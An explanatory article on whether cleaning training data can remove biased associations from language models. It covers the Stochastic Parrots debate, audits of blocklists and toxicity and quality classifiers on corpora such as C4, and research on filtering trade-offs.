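# Can cleaning training data remove statistical associations from language models?

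## Learned associations and the stochastic parrots critique

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of writing taken mostly from the web, and it learns to guess the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The corpus contains grammar and facts along with slurs, stereotypes and other habits of the people who wrote it, and the model learns from all of it together. Developers filter the text before training to try to keep out the harmful parts. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the best-known early account of what such filters miss. People now use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a much broader claim about whether machines understand anything.

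### Predicting the next token

Claude Shannon proposed language models in 1949, and for decades engineers used them as parts of other systems. Speech recognisers, for example, used them to rank possible transcriptions by how much each one looked like ordinary text. Early models usually used five preceding words or fewer. Present models are based on the transformer, a design that takes in far more text, and their output can stay on one topic for paragraphs.

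Training goes one token at a time. The training program shows the model a stretch of text and hides the token that comes next. The model spreads a total probability of 1 over every token in its vocabulary. The program then uncovers the real token and computes a penalty:

penalty = −log P(real next token | preceding tokens)

The penalty is about 0.7 for a token that the model had given a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 for one that it had given 0.01. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Over a whole corpus, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given passage.

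*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) points out that everything that leads a person to continue a sentence one way rather than another ends up in that single score, including world knowledge, mood, belief, truth and personality. The training penalty does not depend on why the writer chose a word, so predicting a word chosen because it was true lowers the penalty as much as predicting one chosen out of prejudice.

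An association, in this setting, is a learned tendency to give one word, fact or attitude a higher probability when another is present. It is a difference between two conditional probabilities. Take the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that", and suppose that a model gives "she" a probability of 0.6 as the next word. Put "surgeon" in place of "nurse", and suppose that the figure falls to 0.2. (The numbers are invented.) The association of "she" with "nurse", measured against "surgeon", is then

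P(she | The nurse said that) − P(she | The surgeon said that) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

The comparison is necessary because "she" is a common word and would get some probability after almost any noun. A model also learns facts as associations, from the same penalty. For example, it learns to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" and a low one after "The capital of Spain is". So a developer can't turn off the learning of stereotypes without also turning off the learning of facts. Any selection has to happen in the training text or at some later point before the output reaches the user.

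### From web text to reply

Collection skews a training corpus before anyone filters it. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that held petabytes of data from eight years of crawling when Bender and colleagues described it. For its 2019 model GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey had found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29, so a young and largely male group chose GPT-2's training data. Surveys of Wikipedia, another common source, found that women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15% of contributors.

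A data filter is a rule or a classifier that decides which text to remove. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick the Common Crawl pages that most resembled pages linked from Reddit. Google built its C4 corpus partly by removing every page that contained a word on a blocklist.

Next comes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict tokens across the whole filtered corpus. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. The journalist Kelsey Piper demonstrates this in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. She typed a question about who was president in 1880 into the base version of GPT-2, and the model continued her sentence with a made-up politician who had resigned under fire and won election to Congress in 1887. In web text, a fragment like hers is usually followed by more prose about the person, and seldom by an answer.

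To get answers, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests and suitable responses. Reinforcement learning, which usually follows, rewards replies the developer prefers, such as accurate ones and, in some cases, refusals. When Piper also asked for her answer in iambic pentameter, the base model continued the text with something about a Mrs. Taylor's old documents, while a tuned model tried to write the verse.

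When a user sends a prompt, the model predicts probabilities for the next token. The system draws one token from them (with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code around this loop, which builds the prompts, calls outside tools and processes the answers. Many services also add a guardrail, a separate classifier that checks prompts or replies. An association can therefore be present in the model but absent from the reply a user sees, and someone who reads only the replies may not be able to tell which stage removed it.

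### What Bender and colleagues argued in 2021

Linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, both of the University of Washington, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had studied AI ethics at Google. Mitchell signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and Google reportedly fired both her and Gebru over it. Besides training data, the paper discusses topics such as the energy that large models consume and the research effort they divert. It reports no experiment and argues from other people's findings.

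Several of those findings concern associations as defined above. Hutchinson and colleagues found that BERT, a Google language model, linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words. Gehman and colleagues showed that models like GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts. They also found that GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums.

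Bender and colleagues grant that a word filter could remove some of the most openly derogatory words from training data. But they place biased language on a continuum that runs from slurs, through contested labels such as "illegals", to phrases whose bias is subtle. "Women doctors", for example, implies that doctors are men by default, and calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" casts her as childish and makes the sexism look normal. No list of taboo words would contain "women", "doctors" or "tantrum", and a filter that checks words one by one would miss the bias because it comes from how the words are combined.

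Filters also remove text that developers would want to keep. The C4 blocklist included "twink", a slang word among gay men, so Bender and colleagues argue that it reduced the amount of text from websites that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. On those sites, people reclaim slurs and describe their own group kindly. If the filter removes friendly uses of a word but misses hostile text that avoids the listed terms, the association between the group and hostility could even grow. The argument is plausible, but in 2021 it rested on the contents of the list and not on a count of the pages lost. Bender and colleagues make a similar complaint about the GPT-3 filter, which was reportedly good at removing gibberish, but nobody had measured what else it removed.

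"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that developers cannot rely on audits to find whatever bias remains after training. Auditors usually score a model's output with automatic tools, which have their own biases. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mentioned certain marginalised groups. Auditors must also decide in advance which groups to check. Most existing audits started from categories in American law, such as race and gender, and would overlook a group that suffers discrimination only in another country. Any fixed definition of offensive content will also conflict with some people's views, because those views differ and change. Men and women judge online sexual harassment differently, for instance, and the #MeToo movement shifted opinion about conduct that many had excused.

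"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers decide from the start what to put into a corpus, seek out communities that the web under-represents, and budget for documenting where the text came from and why it was chosen. They should then collect only as much text as they can afford to document. Otherwise they end up with what the paper calls "documentation debt", a corpus that nobody documented at the start and that is now too big to document. The paper acknowledges that even a well-chosen corpus becomes outdated as social movements change how people write, and suggests that fine-tuning on carefully chosen text might bring a model up to date.

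The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a different part of the paper, on why readers take machine text for meaningful speech. People who hear or read language assume that somebody meant something by it. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". Bender later explained both words in an interview (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, in *Unsafe AI for Education*). "Stochastic" means randomised according to a probability distribution, so the output need not repeat the corpus word for word. She would rather people read "parrot" as the verb, meaning to repeat without understanding, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. She also recalled that she and her co-authors felt this part of the paper was risky.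 In late 2020 most people still used language models as components of larger systems, and few used them to write.

Readers have drawn two further conclusions that the paper does not contain. The first is that cleaning data is futile. The paper recommends careful curation and objects to collecting everything and filtering it afterwards. Its phrase "doomed to failure" refers to the hope that size alone will make a dataset inclusive, not to cleaning. The paper also quotes Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu, who call it a fantasy to feed AI systems the world's beauty, ugliness and cruelty and expect only the beauty back, but it uses their remark to argue for choosing training data carefully.

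The other conclusion is that a model's outputs stay unpredictable however clean its data. The paper doesn't state this. Readers infer it from the paper's account of generation, reasoning that if a model builds each sentence by sampling from probabilities, no treatment of the corpus could guarantee what any one reply will contain. The inference may well be right, but it needs evidence beyond a citation of the 2021 paper.

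### Goldberg's two complaints

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, published *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021) within weeks of the original paper's final version. He endorsed most of the paper, but his first complaint was that its subtitle, which asks whether language models can be too big, focuses readers on the wrong problem. He argued that a small model trained on bad text will be just as racist or sexist as a large one, and that people who learn to fear size may conclude that small models are safe.

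Gebru answered on social media that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" counted the size of the training data as part of the size of the model. Goldberg replied that even so, the paper had shown only that a large corpus doesn't guarantee diversity, not that a large corpus does harm. One commenter on his post argued that scale does matter for inspection, because researchers could work out by brute force how a model with a hundred parameters behaved but cannot do that with GPT-3. Another pointed out that small datasets can leave out minorities. The German Credit Dataset, a standard resource in fairness research, has only 1,000 entries, so it will almost inevitably miss the roughly 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority in Germany. The same commenter warned that hand-picking data can replace the arbitrary mix found on the web with a selection shaped by the researcher's prejudices.

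Goldberg seems to be right about associations specifically. The definition doesn't refer to size, and a small model can learn to associate nurses with "she" as readily as a large one. Size matters when developers try to clean the training data. Nobody can read the 570 gigabytes of text behind GPT-3, so developers have to rely on a filter.

His second complaint was political. Goldberg read the paper as demanding that models reflect the world as the paper's authors think it should be, without acknowledging that a model might properly reflect its data as they are. Historians and sociologists may want a model of some body of text with all its prejudices intact. A model trained on text without slurs will also be useless for detecting them. He suggested that if a chatbot shouldn't use slurs, perhaps the application should block them, not the language model.

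One commenter objected that the paper makes no such demand, and that its passage on harms describes what may happen if a developer releases such a model. Another, who signed as MadamePratolungo, accused Goldberg of confusing the scraped web with the world. Goldberg answered that he had meant only the data, and that text from Reddit shows how people write on Reddit. She replied that GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism, although the great majority of about two billion Muslims are not violent, and that few uses call for a text generator with that fault. Goldberg had also conceded that current models probably don't mirror even their own data, because they tend to over-represent what is common and under-represent what is rare. This matters for any attempt to clean a corpus, because a skew in the data could become stronger in the model.

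### Does fine-tuning make the description obsolete?

Piper's article attacks the phrase "stochastic parrot", which she argues described base models when fine-tuning was just beginning. She attributes almost all the intelligent behaviour that people now see to this later training. In her view, calling ChatGPT or Claude a next-word guesser has a little truth to it but leaves readers worse informed than before. She tried another prompt on the base version of GPT-2, asking it to say something incredibly racist. It rambled about people who use the word "racist" instead of treating the prompt as a request and refusing it, as a tuned chatbot does.

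A reader of The Argument commented under the article that language models are still next-token predictors at every stage. The reader said that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions and the hidden part of the prompt shifts it further, but nearly all the information is still in the base model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander called this view a confusion of levels. He argues that an AI predicts tokens on the same level that a human brain predicts sense data, and that on levels where prediction describes a person poorly, it also describes an AI poorly.

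Piper and her critic can both be right about associations. A tuned model still assigns a probability to every next token, so the definition still applies to it, and an investigator can compare its probabilities for "nurse" and "surgeon" before and after tuning. Those probabilities may have changed a great deal, as Piper argues, while the material they came from is still there, as her critic argues. A refusal doesn't decide between these views, because a model may refuse a request and still have the association. The 2021 paper offers little help here because it mentions fine-tuning for behaviour only in passing, and the models it discusses were mostly base models or components of other systems.

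### World models and new proofs

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that a language model produces text without intending to communicate anything, and without drawing on a model of the world or of what its reader is thinking. Researchers have tested the claim about a model of the world using Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that encoded which discs lay on which squares. When they altered that pattern, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*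 (2025) compares the model to a crow that calls out legal moves during a game. The players then discover two sorts of seeds set out in a grid that matches the board, which makes it hard to maintain that the crow only mimics. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models and report that all seven recovered the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99%.

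Other researchers read the Othello evidence differently. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a test of how a trained model adapts to new tasks, based on the premise that a model that works from the state of the board should continue to do so. The Othello model seemed to rely on rules of thumb instead. Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives a working definition on which researchers have begun to converge: an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. A model can meet that standard and still use the representation inconsistently. In October 2026, the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues still gave separate sections to the evidence for and against. The flat denial of 2021 looks too strong for Othello, but the question is still open for a chatbot talking about hospitals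 or elections.

Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to several models, with rules that cut against the usual patterns of text, and gave no sample sentences. A model that only repeated familiar patterns should have failed, because those patterns led to wrong answers. Across three families of rules, the models moved in the direction the instructions called for, some much further than others, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues set out to refute a "strong" hypothesis that people often take the phrase "stochastic parrots" to imply, that surface statistics explain everything a model does. They did not address what the phrase originally meant. They also found that what sounds superficially plausible still strongly constrained the output.

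Results in mathematics also count against the critique. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász describes his field as in turmoil over results from the leading models. The training data can't have contained the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Bender answers the objection that models produce new text by saying that "stochastic" never meant verbatim. That explains new sentences well enough but new theorems badly, since haphazard stitching doesn't produce hundreds of solutions.

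Critics of the release mostly raise other concerns. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution of mathematics. They argue that mathematicians should believe a theorem only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that people cannot keep up with 722 manuscripts. This argument is about what mathematicians need, and it would hold whether or not the model understood its own proofs. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, reports from daily use that the models still need considerable supervision. He asks two or three other models to find flaws in a promising argument, then reads it critically himself.

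Bender and Alex Hanna still defend the critique and restated in 2025 that the models only manipulate the form of language, while Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), called the parrot label an insult to people's intelligence. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes a position between them. It drops the metaphor for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, but grants that even very advanced models still produce claims with nothing built in to make them true. On the evidence of 2026, the critique is wrong that models combine words "haphazardly", and whether they do so "without any reference to meaning" depends on how meaning is defined.

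### Why the claim about bias doesn't depend on the parrot

Even if the critics are right that a model has a rich and accurate picture of the world, it was still trained to predict what people wrote. If they wrote "women doctors" far more often than "men doctors", a model that predicts the same imbalance gets a lower penalty in training than one that doesn't. Knowing that many doctors are women won't reduce that penalty, because the task is to predict what people write about doctors, not how many doctors are women. Understanding may even make the problem worse, because a model that grasps the tone of a passage can detect the scorn in "tantrum" that a cruder model would miss.

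People understand what they say, yet their speech still reflects their biases, as Bender and colleagues themselves observe. In *🎯🦜* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio goes through the parrot passage sentence by sentence. He attributes the bias in a model's language to the training corpus, and so treats the claim about bias as different in kind from the claim about grounding in the world.

*Emergent World Representations* trained one version of Othello-GPT on synthetic games and another on championship games. It then mapped which parts of the model's internal representation of the board influenced each prediction, and the maps for the two versions differed greatly. The rules of Othello were the same for both, and the difference came from the games each version was trained on.

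The claim about inherited bias has its own weak points, which concern the size of the effects. Bender and colleagues expected models to amplify the biases in their data as well as reproduce them. How much models amplify bias, how much of that amplification reaches users after fine-tuning, and what effect a filter has all need to be measured. A blocklist should weaken an association if the pages it removes contain most instances of the pairing, but it should barely affect a pairing that occurs throughout ordinary prose, as "women doctors" does.

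## How training data is filtered

Developers usually run a raw web crawl through a series of filters, most of which have nothing to do with harm. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) lists the rules Google used to build C4 from pages that Common Crawl had collected in April 2019. Google's researchers dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, or a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. They also kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. Only one rule, the blocklist, concerned offensive content.

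### Blocklists

In C4, a single match with the blocklist removed the whole page. Other filters work on sentences or, in some recent experiments, on single tokens. Blocklists take little enough compute to run over billions of pages, and anyone can read the list to see what it covers. But they match words regardless of what the rest of the page is about.

The C4 list has about 400 entries. Bender and colleagues noted that nearly all of them relate to sex, with a handful of racial slurs and terms such as "swastika". The list came from Shutterstock, a stock image company. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used it to clean up its search suggestions and recommendations. For each word, Shutterstock asked whether it would want to suggest that people look at such a thing, and it warned that the answers were subjective. That test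 makes sense for an image search, but the list includes "sex", which is a normal word in a medical article or a law against discrimination.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist removed just under 8% of the pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but it removed 21% of the text, reducing it from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so the blocklist partly filtered pages by length.

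Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers checked by hand, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The 2021 stochastic parrots paper did not include such a count. These figures support its complaint, but they also suggest that most of the removed pages in the sample were of the kind the list was meant to catch.

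Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues later counted 447,032 pages in African American Language before the blocklist and 280,604 after it, a loss of 37%.

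Both teams used the same dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets and seems to do badly on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to read some of the pages it selected. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. So the 42% probably reflects the loss of both people's own writing and spam, in unknown proportions.

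The blocklist also missed a lot of unsuitable text. Among the pages in African American Language that stayed in C4, the native speakers judged 28.9% inappropriate for a model to imitate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Many contained listed words with asterisks in place of letters, or misspellings such as "fuk". The percentages are rough because the speakers hardly agreed with one another on these two questions. Both rates were higher before the blocklist was applied, which suggests that it partly worked.

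A list of rude words is less able to filter out attitudes expressed in ordinary words. In the filtered C4, Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". They then asked a model trained on C4 thousands of questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Its answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". Dodge and colleagues note that they did not show that the difference in tone caused the model's bias. The difference was smaller in C4's New York Times articles, at 4.5 percentage points, and absent in its Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources may affect this association more than a list of rude words does.

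Other word lists can match harmless text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested the Shutterstock list alongside one drawn from Hatebase, a collection of slurs. The Shutterstock list mostly matched words about pornography. The Hatebase list's five most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". *Fietje* (2024), a report on a Dutch language model, says that its list includes words with innocent meanings, such as "zak", which can mean "bag" or be used as an insult. The developers accepted losing some harmless text because they were giving an existing model further training and wanted only high-quality text. They planned to add automatic classifiers later.

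### Toxicity classifiers and the threshold

A toxicity classifier can take into account the sentence or page around a word. To build one, developers collect texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The classifier gives each new text a score, typically between 0 and 1. Developers pick a threshold, and the filter removes every text that scores above it.

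Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of unwanted text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that was unwanted. A filter can have high recall but low precision if it also removes a lot of acceptable text.

Suppose a crawl has 100 million documents, of which 1 million (1%) are unwanted. A filter with 95% recall removes 950,000 of the unwanted documents and misses 50,000. If it also flags 2% of the 99 million harmless documents, it removes 1.98 million of those.

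precision = 950,000 / (950,000 + 1,980,000) ≈ 32%

About two-thirds of the documents the filter removes are harmless, even though it keeps 98% of harmless documents, because harmless documents outnumber unwanted ones by 99 to 1. A developer may still find this tradeoff worthwhile, since the share of unwanted documents falls from one in 100 to about one in 1,900 and the corpus loses only 2% of its harmless text. The tradeoff is worse for a group whose writing makes up much of that 2%. An average removal rate can hide differences between groups as large as the one Dodge and colleagues found, 42% versus 6.2%.

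Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two show what might happen to the same crawl at a lower and a higher threshold (again with invented numbers).

| Threshold | Recall | Unwanted documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 10,000 | 5.94 million | 14% |
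| 0.5 | 95% | 50,000 | 1.98 million | 32% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 300,000 | 198,000 | 78% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 removes another 40,000 unwanted documents, but also removes 99 harmless documents for each of them. Raising it to 0.8 instead keeps almost 1.8 million more harmless documents, along with another 250,000 unwanted ones. The best threshold depends on how much harm an unwanted document does in training, which the classifier can't measure.

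Stranisci and Hardmeier compared two classifiers on sentences that mentioned named people, using a threshold of 0.8 in line with earlier research. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, and profanity-check, which the developers of the Pile corpus had used, flagged 2,155. A third classifier, from the open corpus Dolma, flagged 2,649, and profanity-check agreed with it on only 35.8% of those. Two developers who both report removing toxic text may therefore have removed quite different sentences.

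Filtering is difficult partly because pages about hatred and hateful pages use many of the same words. *Towards Safer Pretraining* sorts harmful pages by intent, separating those that merely discuss a harmful topic from toxic ones, and presents a classifier, HarmFormer, for filtering them. This distinction should improve precision. It helps less with recall on subtle bias, because a classifier trained mostly on insults may give a low score to a sentence that calls a woman's complaint a "tantrum". A threshold low enough to catch that sentence would also remove a lot of ordinary prose.

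### Quality classifiers

Developers train a quality classifier to recognise good writing instead of harm. They choose text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and a random sample of web pages to represent the rest. The classifier learns to tell the two apart, and the filter removes pages that don't look enough like the good text. The GPT-3 filter worked this way.

Quality filtering can increase the share of toxic text in a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier found this with two quality classifiers, each built from 50,000 good documents and 50,000 random ones. The first took its good documents from Wikipedia. It removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of those that other filters had flagged as toxic. The second used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the toxic ones. The toxic share of the corpus therefore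 rose in both cases, by about a quarter with OpenWebText.

These classifiers were small, and a better one might do more. Still, the result makes sense, because toxic sentences can be fluent and well punctuated, and pages that people share on Reddit can be rude.

### Two-stage pipelines

Running a large classifier over a whole crawl takes a lot of compute. A developer can instead start with a filter that needs little compute, then run the large classifier only on the texts that filter flags. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* used this kind of pipeline to remove text about dangerous biology.

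Take the same 100 million documents. Suppose that a broad blocklist matches 99% of the unwanted documents and 10% of the harmless ones. The classifier then has to score 10.9 million documents instead of 100 million. If it catches 96% of the unwanted documents it receives, the recall of the whole pipeline is

0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 95%

which is the same as before. If it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless documents it receives, the pipeline removes only 198,000 of them, and precision rises from 32% to 83%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller. Harmless documents that contain a listed word are the ones most likely to confuse a classifier, and if it flagged 10% of them, precision would fall to about 49%.

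The first stage also limits recall, because the classifier scores only the documents that the blocklist flags. A long enough list can keep this limit high for slurs or the names of viruses. For a stereotype written in ordinary words, the blocklist may miss nearly every relevant document, so a better classifier would make little difference.

### Whose text the filters flag

The C4 audit covered one blocklist. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., June 2026) tested four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier made by retraining Google's BERT on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged.

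| System | Type | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase list | filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to nearly 2 times as often as cisgender ones. The other three filters did not, so Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often is too strong for those three on this comparison. Results for women were similar, with the Shutterstock list flagging 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

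The rates are high because of how Stranisci and colleagues chose the sentences. They describe the sample as 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the table does not show that a blocklist removes three-quarters of all text about transgender people. The description is also inconsistent with the table. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. The contrast between groups may well be real, since it fits what Dodge and colleagues found for sexual orientation, but the exact percentages call for caution.

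The audit also looked for text that the filters had missed. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948 (about 1.1%) in its category for toxic or demeaning content. This figure comes from a single guardrail, which may have misclassified some of them. One sentence that all four filters missed was an advertisement for sex webcams that the human annotators considered demeaning. Dolma's classifier also mistakenly flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

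Stranisci and colleagues had two annotators read 500 sentences and decide whether they would remove each one. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. This would imply a precision of 11.5%, much worse than in the invented example above, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. These are likely to be the doubtful cases, so precision on ordinary web text could be a good deal higher. The annotators were both linguistics students working as interns, and they agreed on 85% of the sentences. Two people who would each keep nearly everything will often agree by chance, and corrected for this, their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A larger and more varied group might also make different decisions about what to remove.

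Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with White Americans. Thirteen gave lower average scores to the African American Language texts and so would be more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which is surprising, since Wikipedia contains little African American Language. They compared average scores, which don't show how many texts a developer would lose at a given threshold.

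A second test compared kinds of text within African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters favored transcripts of natural conversation over song lyrics and tweets. But few such transcripts exist on the web, so a developer who relaxed the filters would mostly get more lyrics and tweets. African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

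Removal rates can also differ between groups for legitimate reasons. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people in the removed sentences and found that the most common one for Western women was pornographic actor. Part of the gap between women and men therefore comes from text about pornography, which many developers want to remove. The remaining corpus still has fewer sentences about women.

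### What developers disclose

All of these audits depend on filters and corpora that researchers can inspect, but the leading developers publish little about theirs. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to harmful text. Some developers used only sources they trusted, or followed links that Reddit users had approved. Others used quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word rules or lists of banned websites. A few involved human reviewers, and some only referred to a safety policy. Google, for instance, said in its Gemini report that it filtered data based on company policies but did not describe the method.

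For ten models, including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, they found no mention of filtering for harm. Two of these, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their developers had less reason to discuss filtering. A missing description doesn't prove that the developer had no filter. EleutherAI observed that some developers report filtering for safety, but none describe how they do it, how much text they remove or how it affects what the model can do.

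Stranisci and Hardmeier attribute this to a loss of interest. They say the 2021 stochastic parrots paper prompted a period of open work on filters, and that developers then turned to controls applied after pretraining. The dates fit only partly, because Google built C4, their main example from that period, in 2019. Their conclusion about secrecy is better supported than their conclusion about lost interest, because a company can filter heavily without disclosing it.

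### Why large developers may filter less for quality

Developers also have a reason to want more text. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used recipe for filtering Common Crawl, keeps about 1% of it, or 3.8 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, this is too little to train a model with a trillion parameters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a developer with enough computing power should filter for quality at all.

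In one study, researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter, which required a few common English words such as "the" and "of", kept about half of the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, often passing over the same text many times, and measured how well each model predicted three cleaner collections of text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions, given enough training.

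Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk to the training data, including real web pages with their words in random order. With enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with these scrambled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered normal text by eight to one, and the model was still improving when that run ended. Random strings of letters usually made models worse, but the harm was smaller in larger models.

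Their explanation is that a large model has room to keep useless patterns apart from useful ones. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, a linear one that must learn several unrelated tasks at once. If the model has room for r patterns, its lowest possible error is

error = noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where the σ terms are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. The model learns the r strongest and pays for each one it leaves out. Once r is as large as the number of patterns, the extra terms vanish, and learning the junk no longer gets in the way of anything else. A transformer is far more complicated, so the proof only illustrates the idea.

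Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens. They estimate that dropping the filter would start to help at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run for which they had an estimate. According to a forecast they cite, training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Below the 10³⁰ threshold, developers who lack the compute to train on everything still gain from choosing the better pages, though the best filter may get looser as their compute grows.

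These experiments don't settle whether to filter for safety. They measured how well models predicted clean text and answered questions in standard tests. A model can improve on both while learning more slurs and stereotypes, which the study didn't measure. If the explanation about spare room is right, a large model also learns the unwanted patterns but keeps them from interfering with the rest of what it learns. That is fine when the unwanted text is a broken menu or a page of repeated links, but when it is abuse, developers worry that the model will be able to reproduce it.

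Mohri and colleagues also expect false information that looks like good writing to harm models of any size. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. They checked Common Crawl pages on topics such as astronomy and genetics and found little of this, but they did not look at how pages describe groups of people. A stereotype in a well-written article has the same form as their example, so no quality filter would remove it.

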